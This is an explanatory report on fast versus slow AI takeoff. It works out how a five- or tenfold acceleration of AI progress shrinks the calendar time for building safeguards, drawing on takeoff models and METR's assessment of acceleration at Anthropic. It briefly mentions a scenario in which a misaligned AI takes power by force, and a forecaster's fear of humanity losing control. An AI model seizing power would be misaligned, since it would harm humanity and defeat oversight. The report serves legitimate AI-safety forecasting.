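# Fast and slow AI takeoff: how a five-fold or ten-fold acceleration of AI progress changes the time for safety work

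## What takeoff and research acceleration mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems contribute so much to AI research that further AI progress becomes markedly faster. This matters for safety because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company expects that, at the usual pace of progress, its models will be able to break into well-defended computer networks in a year. The monitoring needed to contain such a model also takes a year to build, so it would be ready just in time. If AI progress becomes five times faster while work on the monitoring continues at its old pace, the capability arrives after about ten weeks, with more than nine months of work on the safeguard still to do. Much of the dispute over "fast" and "slow" takeoff is about whether something like this will happen, and how much warning would come first.

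The *window for safety action* is the calendar time between a warning sign and the capability that safeguards must be ready for. Tom Davidson, who modeled takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains in his *Takeoff speeds report* why a faster takeoff narrows this window. People have less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and fewer of them are paying attention. Researchers also have less time with AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Davidson expects alignment work (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend) to be especially valuable on those systems. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly said that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown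 Calls*, 2026).

### What "fast" and "slow" have meant

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument does not establish how long the explosion would take, or whether the improvement from each machine to the next would stay the same size or shrink. Much of the modern debate is about whether it would shrink.

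In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Most people arguing about takeoff in 2026 disagree about whether it will take months or years, both of which are moderate on Bostrom's scale.

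In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore means that the economy grows about six times as fast as it does today, and later much faster.

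Davidson turns the test into the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If the doubling time falls from 24 years to 8, then to 2, then to 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In the historical data he uses, all five doublings since 1913 have ratios below 2, and the four between 1100 and 1913 have ratios between 2 and 3. The ratio may have exceeded 4 around the agricultural revolution.

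For his own forecasts, Davidson prefers to measure takeoff by what AI can do. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means the switch would be profitable and organisations could make it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as automated driving might mark the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

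The period Davidson measures ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's central guess is that the climb from 20% to 100% takes about three years, and that superintelligence follows in less than one more year. Because the two estimates cover different periods, people could mistake them for competing slow and fast views of takeoff, even though both are Davidson's.

### Steepness, impact and start date

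A fast takeoff can be gradual rather than sudden. A quantity that doubles every month follows a smooth curve and still grows about four-thousandfold in a year. In Davidson's model, capabilities improve continuously with research effort, yet takeoff can take less than a year. With continuous progress, developers would encounter weaker versions of a dangerous model before the dangerous one, but newer versions might replace them before developers had time to study them.

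Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in its effects on the world. Either could be faster than the other. Regulation and slow adoption could spread the economic effects of very capable AI over decades. Or adoption could speed up as AI improves, so that impact accelerates more sharply than capability. In his extreme case, rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system takes power by force. Physical inputs can also limit impact. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with fixed capital and technology raises world output only about fourfold. Economic statistics are therefore a poor guide to when the safeguard in the opening example is needed, because the capability it must contain could exist inside a company well before growth figures change.

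In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures acceleration by progress in physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

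On the classic fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated factories and chip production as well as automated research, and the world becomes unrecognisable over a few years. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid stagnating. Cotra suspects that these sceptics often expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work) quite soon, though they doubt that much would follow quickly from it.

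That last disagreement is about duration, which is easy to overlook when people forecast dates. The dates often refer to different events, too. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who discuss "timelines" have different milestones in mind, including AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do every digital task. The choice of milestone can change the forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

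Start date and duration are also linked, but the direction of the link depends on whether the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed. Davidson holds it fixed and writes that a faster takeoff means a later arrival of AGI, because if early systems give researchers little help, takeoff is abrupt but begins late. Cotra writes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect later milestones. She is comparing people who disagree about the difficulty, and someone who thinks AI research is hard to automate will tend to expect both a late start and a slow takeoff. Davidson's model also shows this pattern when the difficulty varies.

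### Three quantities called "acceleration"

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. In headlines, "the acceleration" can mean either of two numbers that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* draws from the assessment. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

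The 12 is the staff's own guess at their *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make an equally faster company. Someone who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still wait days for an experiment to finish. Counts of output are an even less direct measure of research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but the extra code may not be as valuable as the old.

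The 1.9 is a *progress multiplier*, which is overall capability progress per calendar month divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research. It includes progress from every source, including the larger computers that companies use to train their models.

The *software multiplier* lies between the two and is the same ratio for progress in algorithms, data and training methods only. It is measured separately because AI can improve software directly, whereas more chips have to be manufactured. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the software multiplier there was probably somewhat higher than the progress multiplier, since training compute kept growing at its old pace while the overall pace of progress nearly doubled.

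These three quantities can differ several-fold at the same company in the same month, and "AI makes research ten times faster" could refer to any of them. From here on, this report labels each figure with the quantity it measures, except that a "5x" or "10x" without a label is a progress multiplier.

None of the three requires AI to work alone. Anthropic uses *recursive self-improvement* for the extreme case, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In the wider sense, it is a loop in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then do more of the building, and this can happen even with people still in charge. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. Months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research might accelerate substantially before full automation.

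### What progress is measured in

A multiplier needs something to multiply. Models of takeoff mostly use *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation in a training run with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson writes it as a product:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If one unit of computation with 2025 algorithms achieves what ten units achieved with 2020 algorithms, software has improved tenfold. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. Takeoff time depends on how much effective compute must grow and how fast it grows. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, which is four factors of ten. In his model, effective compute grows by about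 half a factor of ten a year with human effort alone, so this growth takes eight years, and automated research shortens it. The model is simple partly because it treats every new idea as a reduction in the computation needed and does not include training data as a separate input.

*Experiment compute* is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the computing power used to train a finished model or serve it to customers. AI can produce many more ideas without providing the chips to test them, so METR considered experiment compute separately from training compute when it looked for obstacles to further acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

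Nobody can read effective compute off a finished model, so measured progress usually means test scores. Single benchmarks are a poor ruler because models soon reach the top of them. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results together. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

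score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50% on it. The index can therefore use easy benchmarks to distinguish between weak models and hard benchmarks to distinguish between strong ones, while placing them all on the same scale. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, so the index can't show that one model is twice as capable as another. It can show that capability is rising twice as fast as before, provided that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models. METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of the AECI's slope after October 2025 to its slope before.

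*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. METR cautions that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may overstate the improvement in real work.

Every multiplier is relative to a *baseline rate*, the pace of AI progress before AI contributed much to AI research. METR's reference period is March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. These baselines may differ. If AI tools had already made research 20% faster during METR's reference period, progress at twice that period's rate would be 2.4 times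 the pace without AI. METR worries instead that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later acceleration look larger than it is.

A *baseline month* is the amount of progress made in one calendar month at the baseline rate. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude changed over two dozen baseline months. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photograph or search the internet. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work unaided for more than 30 hours and build a workplace chat application. At 5x, a change of that size would take a little under five months.

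## How much calendar time is left at 5x and at 10x

If progress runs at a steady multiplier s, every calendar month contains s baseline months. A gap of G baseline months between a warning sign and the capability it warns of therefore takes

W = G / s

calendar months, and W is the window for safety action. A gap of 24 baseline months takes 12 months at 2x, 4.8 months at 5x and 2.4 months at 10x.

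The 24 months and the doubling times used below are illustrative. Nobody has measured, for example, the gap between the first model that finds serious software flaws and the first that can break into a well-defended network unaided. The formula also assumes that the dangerous capability arrives after a fixed amount of general progress, but hacking skill could easily improve faster or slower than the average of many benchmarks. The proportions are the same for any gap, so a reader who thinks it is 12 baseline months can halve these windows.

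Each doubling of the multiplier halves the window, so each doubling removes fewer months than the last. Going from the baseline rate to 2x removes 12 of the 24 months. Going from 2x to 5x removes another 7.2, leaving 4.8 months, a fifth of the original time. Going from 5x to 10x removes only 2.4 more.

Whether the last few months matter depends on how long the safeguard takes. Suppose that work on it begins at the warning sign and doesn't speed up. A safeguard that takes a year is ready in time only up to 2x, so it is far too late at both 5x and 10x, and the difference between them hardly matters. One that takes three months is ready in time up to 8x, so it is ready at 5x but not at 10x. In general, a safeguard that takes L calendar months is ready in time only if s is at most G/L.

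A delay of a given length uses up proportionally more of the window as progress speeds up. If a company spends a month arguing about whether a warning is genuine, it uses up a twelfth of the window at 2x, about a fifth at 5x and more than two-fifths at 10x. A three-month review of a new model spans 6 baseline months of progress at 2x and 30 at 10x. At that speed, a capability that was 24 baseline months away when the review began would exist before the review ended.

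### Three paths from 5x to 10x

The calculations so far use a constant multiplier, but the multiplier will probably rise if better AI keeps speeding up research. In that case, the progress made in a period is the area under the curve of the multiplier against time, and the window closes when that area reaches G. How long the multiplier takes to rise from 5x to 10x determines whether people get a stable period at 5x in which to adapt.

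Suppose the multiplier doubles every four calendar months. The passage then takes four months by definition. The multiplier averages about 7.2 over that time, so the amount of progress is

(10 − 5) × 4 / ln 2 ≈ 29 baseline months

(ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69). This is more than the 24-month gap in the example. If a government sees 5x but waits until 10x to act, the capability it was worried about will already exist.

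The calendar time between multipliers is longer if the extra speed doubles at a fixed rate, rather than the total speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers this way, subtracting 1 first because an uplift of 1 means no help. Applied to the progress multiplier, with the extra speed doubling every four months, the method gives 8 months from 2x to 5x instead of 5.3, and 4.7 months from 5x to 10x instead of 4.

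Alternatively, the multiplier could double with every 12 baseline months of progress, however long those take. This is closer to the idea of a feedback loop, since research speeds up because the AI has improved and not because time has passed. If g is the number of baseline months since the multiplier stood at s1, then

s = s1 × 2^(g/12)

One baseline month takes 1/s calendar months. Adding up 1/s over all the progress between s1 and a later multiplier s2 gives the calendar time:

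t = (12 / ln 2) × (1/s1 − 1/s2)

The first factor is about 17.3, so the climb from 2x to 5x takes 17.3 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 5.2 months, and the climb from 5x to 10x takes 17.3 × (0.2 − 0.1), or 1.7 months. Rodriguez warns that in such a loop each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it helps to build the next one.

A rising multiplier also shortens the window that a constant one would leave. This is how long a gap of 24 baseline months lasts, in calendar months, for a warning that comes at each pace:

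| Behaviour of the multiplier after the warning | Warning at 2x | Warning at 5x | Warning at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 12 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Doubles every 4 calendar months | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Doubles every 12 baseline months | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The two rising paths give the same window at 2x, which is roughly the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026. With these doubling times, they stay within about 10% of each other for the next five months. METR's method could not tell them apart in that period, because its range for the current pace runs from 1.3x to 3x. Seven months after 2x, one path has reached 6.7x and the other has passed 10x.

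When the multiplier doubles every four calendar months, each baseline month of progress adds a fixed amount to it, about 0.17. When it doubles every 12 baseline months, each baseline month raises it by a fixed percentage, about 6%. The two increases are equal at 3x, and above 3x the percentage increase is larger.

### Why the formula reaches infinity

If the multiplier keeps doubling every 12 baseline months after 10x, it becomes infinite in another 1.7 calendar months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into that time. The doubling from 10x to 20x takes about 26 days, the next takes 13, and the one after that takes less than a week.

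Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines why models of this kind diverge. The standard equation makes the growth of a capability A proportional to A raised to some power r:

dA/dt = kA^r

Growth is exponential if r equals 1, but if r is above 1 it follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a definite date. The path on which the pace doubles every 12 baseline months is hyperbolic, because each baseline month multiplies effective compute by the same factor, so the growth rate rises as a power of effective compute.

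Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Something the equation leaves out stops the real process first. The 1.7 months after 10x follow from assuming that 12 baseline months always double the pace, so they are not a forecast. The infinity shows that this assumption must fail at some point, but we can't tell from the formula whether it fails at 6x or at 600x.

The formula leaves out what Ord calls the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. A new model can't speed up research until developers have trained it and put it to work. If that always takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of generations can fit into a year, and progress can't become infinite however much each generation improves on the last. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so they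 were roughly one to two months apart. At that pace, developers would finish about one new model in the 1.7 months between 5x and 10x. The doublings after 10x would soon need several new models a month.

Rapid growth is still possible. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, for example when the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. Effective compute then grows as an exponential of an exponential, as it does when the multiplier doubles every four calendar months. A hyperbolic model could also be accurate until shortly before the date at which it predicts infinity, and the curve is so steep near that date that capabilities would already have risen enormously.

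### A ceiling below 10x

If something holds the multiplier below 10x, the period between 5x and 10x never ends. This could happen because experiments take time to run however many ideas the AI produces, or because good ideas run out as fast as AI improves. A ceiling on the multiplier also sets a minimum length for the window, equal to the gap divided by the ceiling. With a gap of 24 baseline months and a ceiling of 3x, the window lasts at least eight calendar months.

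A ceiling of 8x guarantees only three months, slightly more than the 2.4 months at 10x. A forecast that acceleration will level off is therefore not very reassuring unless it specifies the level. Timing matters too, because a company that takes several years to reach 8x gives regulators far longer to prepare than one that reaches it by next summer, even though the final window is the same.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

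AI has to make researchers much more than five times faster to make overall progress five times faster. Cotra worked out the relationship for 2x in November 2026, and the same steps extend to 5x and 10x.

The calculation begins with training compute. Suppose that software and training compute each supplied half of the growth in effective compute at the baseline rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the same assumption about recent progress. If AI raises the growth of software by a factor S, the software multiplier, while training compute keeps growing as before, the overall multiplier is the average of S and 1:

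s = (S + 1) / 2, and so S = 2s − 1

Overall AI progress requires a software multiplier of 3 to run at 2x, 9 to run at 5x, and 19 to run at 10x. Cotra estimates that 2x requires a multiplier of about 2.5 to 3.

Other forecasts need this conversion too. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define an "AI R&D progress multiplier" as the number of weeks of research without AI that would match one week with it, counting only software progress. They assign a multiplier of 5 to the superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming work of a company's best engineers faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. They assign 25 to an AI that does the same for the whole job of the best researchers. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, these become overall multipliers of 3x and 13x. Overall progress therefore reaches 5x and 10x between the two milestones, and a reader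 who mistakes the software multiplier of 5 for an overall 5x will overestimate how much the superhuman coder speeds up overall progress.

The next step is from software to labour. To combine labour with experiment compute, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, both powers are one half. With experiment compute still on its old trend, speeding up labour by a factor L speeds up software by only the square root of L:

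S = √L, and so L = S²

Speeding up overall progress 2x therefore takes a labour uplift of 9x, 5x takes 81x, and 10x takes 361x. In this range, doubling the speed of overall progress takes more than four times the labour uplift.

A tenfold uplift is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra warns against picturing it as ten people in place of one, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour. On the same picture, employees of a company where AI progress runs at 10x live through almost a year every day. Their chips still run at ordinary speed, so an overnight experiment would feel to them as if it took months.

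Interviews with AI researchers support the idea that limited computing power restricts what extra labour can achieve, though they don't support any particular exponent. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers estimated how much sooner three, ten and thirty years' worth of normal progress would arrive with advanced AI. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder makes writing code about 100 times faster, but they expect software to advance only five times as fast because people must still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

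### Staying at the new pace

These figures apply at the moment a company reaches each pace. Cotra also corrects for what happens afterwards. As research uses up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more work. At the baseline rate, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Once AI doubles the pace, they use up ideas faster but keep hiring at roughly the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

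For 2x, Cotra starts with a required uplift of about 4 to 9, because she allows a software multiplier of 2 to 3. After several months of faster progress, she raises the estimate to perhaps 10, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less. She notes that this is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. METR gives those reports very little weight, so the match only weakly supports the formula.

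The correction is much larger at higher speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that before AI helped, research input (labour and experiment compute combined) had to grow by 50% a year to keep software progress steady. A company at 5x makes nine months' worth of software progress in one month. Offsetting the easy ideas it uses up would take nine months of growth in research input, a factor of 1.36, but ordinary hiring and chip purchases provide only one month's growth, a factor of 1.03. AI labour must supply the remaining factor of 1.31. Because of the square root, the required uplift rises by a factor of 1.31², or about 1.7, from 81 to roughly 140 in a single month. At 10x, it rises from 361 to about 1,200.

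A real company would reach 5x gradually and use up many of the easier ideas on the way, so its requirement would already exceed 81 by the time it got there.

### How the results move with the assumptions

Leaving that correction aside, the table gives the labour uplift needed for each overall pace when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were:

| Assumption | 2x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
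| Software supplies half of progress; labour and compute count equally | 9 | 81 | 361 |
| Software supplies two-thirds of progress | 6 | 49 | 210 |
| Software supplies one-third of progress | 16 | 169 | 784 |
| Labour has a power of 0.3 and compute 0.7 | 39 | 1,500 | 18,000 |
| Labour is a poor substitute for compute (ρ = −0.2) | 12 | 500 | 62,000 |

Changing software's share of progress from one-third to two-thirds cuts the uplift needed for 10x by a factor of less than four. The relation between labour and chips matters far more. The power of 0.3 comes from an offhand guess by a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, that the Gemini programme might go about five times faster with ten times the compute. Ten raised to the power 0.7 is about five, which leaves 0.3 for labour if the two powers add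 up to one. One person's impression is weak evidence, but a power of 0.3 would make the uplift needed for 10x about fifty times larger.

Additional chips reduce the labour uplift that each software multiplier requires. In the equal-weights case, raising experiment compute to twice its old trend halves the required uplift, from 81 to about 40 at 5x.

The requirement also depends on how much of the observed acceleration is due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to estimate the pace due to AI at 1.7x rather than 2x. This lowers the software multiplier from 3 to 2.4 and the labour uplift from 9 to about 6.

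The bottom row of the table replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with a more general one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines research compute K and labour L as

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where γ is the weight on compute and ρ expresses how easily one input can replace the other. (The paper writes ρ as (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.) As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas, and enough extra labour can produce any speed-up. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements. With compute fixed, more labour then helps less and less, and output approaches a ceiling.

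*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, at ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With software supplying half of progress, the ceiling on overall acceleration is about 15x. A company could therefore still pass 10x if its AI could deliver the 62,000-fold uplift in the table.

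Small changes in ρ change that ceiling a lot. If both inputs have equal weight, the software ceiling is 2 raised to the power 1/|ρ|. At ρ = −0.24, the overall ceiling falls to about 9.5x, and the company passes 5x but never reaches 10x. At ρ = −0.35, the overall ceiling is about 4x, so the company never reaches 5x, and a gap of 24 baseline months always lasts at least six calendar months.

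## The view that acceleration compounds within months

People who expect the fastest takeoff think that any limit on the acceleration of AI progress is far above 10x, and that the acceleration will pass 10x within months of AI taking over most AI research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of superintelligent AI, made an early version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve that intelligence. Good had left open whether these returns would diminish, and Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. Our ancestors became far more capable over a few million years, and he sees no sign that each further gain required exponentially more natural selection. He infers that returns had not begun to diminish steeply by the human level. However, natural selection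 is very different from a research lab, and the fossil record provides no way to estimate how many months AI progress would take.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how many months it would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Their takeoff forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence in December 2027. They take the scenario's date for the superhuman coder, March 2027, as given. They hold training compute fixed, so their multipliers apply only to software progress.

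The superhuman coder must be skilled and use little computing power. The company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, and each copy finishes programming tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the best researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. The superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice that human's lead over the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive field.

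For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to cross it with the same chips and no help from AI. They also estimate how much AI speeds up software progress at each end of the gap. A simulation combines the two:

| Milestone | Software multiplier | Time to the next milestone without AI's help | Simulated time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 3.6 months |
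| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 1.9 months |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | – |

On these central estimates, more than a century of human work takes about nine months. The median estimate for the whole progression is longer, about a year, because the medians of such lopsided distributions usually don't add up to the median of the total.

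The four-year estimate for the first gap is an average of several guesses about what the coder would lack. It might need only new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. Or it might need much more efficient training methods or a scientific breakthrough, either of which would take about five years.

The 19 years for the second gap come from a rule about diminishing returns: each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies the value of an AI researcher's work by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that automating the company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that the superhuman AI researcher takes 5 more. Total research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 over that step. The next step is twice as long on their scale, so research must grow by 1.5², from 15 years to about 34:

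15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19

If the earlier step took 10 years instead of 5, this one would take 60. The estimate for the last gap is even less certain, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to a million years, so the table's figure of 95 years is not very informative.

### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 is an estimate for a company where programming takes almost no time. Companies now spread their chips over many projects, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote code. With a superhuman coder, a company could give all its chips to the most promising project for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Including the gains from smaller experiments, fewer bugs and experiments that test several things at once, they reach a combined estimate of 5.8 and settle on 5.

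For the superhuman AI researcher, they start by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast, which leaves each person a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. They estimate that this cuts progress per hour to 22%, so research goes about 7 times as fast overall. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that speed by 3, and making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which they estimate halves the speed, so the final estimate is that research goes about 26 times as fast.

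Another method gives 24x. Five current or former employees of frontier AI companies estimated how much faster overall progress would be if everyone had 30 copies working at 30 times human speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the average to convert it to software progress, then multiply by the same 2.5 for better researchers.

The two results agree partly because both use that factor, which comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland also rejected a third estimate, 417, as too high. That estimate came from extending the method behind the multiplier of 5, and they concede that its being too high is a reason to suspect the 5 is too high as well.

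The later multipliers extrapolate from an estimate by the same eight people that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of the best employee rather than the median one. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Two such steps beyond the best human give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250, and a further factor of 8 raises it to 2,000.

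### From 5x to 10x in the forecast

These figures also determine how long the passage from 5x to 10x takes. If the multiplier rises by a fixed percentage with each month's worth of human progress, a gap of H such months takes

t = H / ln(m2/m1) × (1/m1 − 1/m2)

calendar months, where m1 and m2 are the multipliers at its two ends. This reproduces the simulated medians for the second and third gaps. With a first gap of four years, the software multiplier takes 3.0 months to rise from 5 to 10 and another 1.8 to reach 25.

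Overall progress reaches 5x at a software multiplier of 9 and 10x at 19, so it goes from 5x to 10x in about 1.7 months. ASI arrives about 7.6 months after 5x and 5.9 months after 10x. To finish a safeguard that takes nine months to build before ASI arrives, people would have to start before they saw 5x.

These figures are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, to beyond 2100. They also asked professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch about the first two gaps, and the group's medians were 6.6 months and a year, roughly two and three times the simulated medians.

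The disagreement over speed is partly about the *return parameter* r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI arrives sooner than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply an r of about 4, while Davidson later estimated 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think his method undercounts new abilities because it mainly measures how much less computation newer algorithms need to match old results. They make an analogy to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best programs.

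They also answer a common objection based on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. According to the objection, if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also change which work gets done. If it picks experiments that are twice as valuable, research advances twice as fast even though each experiment takes as long as before. This answers the objection for research taste if taste can keep improving far beyond the human range. They think it can, because the best researchers are so far ahead of the median that human ability shows no sign of approaching a limit.

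### The November 2026 update

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case by its writers' own estimates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's next model, moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to much earlier forecasts.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the 1.7x acceleration they attribute to AI at Anthropic is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

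All the forecasters now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They now define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have AI systems as its only researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Lifland wrote that his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the 50% point before 2029, and in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he considers the full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027.

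The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, less than 14 months after the update. Lifland fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

The forecasts draw on several ways of extrapolating to the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |
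| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods extend a recent trend without modelling how further automation would change it. The research-taste method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent pace. Another method extends a graph from Anthropic that shows how much of the company's research AI handles at each level of independence. The latest date comes from an exponential curve fitted to staff guesses about their productivity. Lifland and colleagues note that the curve may rise too slowly and the guesses may be too high, errors that would shift the date in opposite directions.

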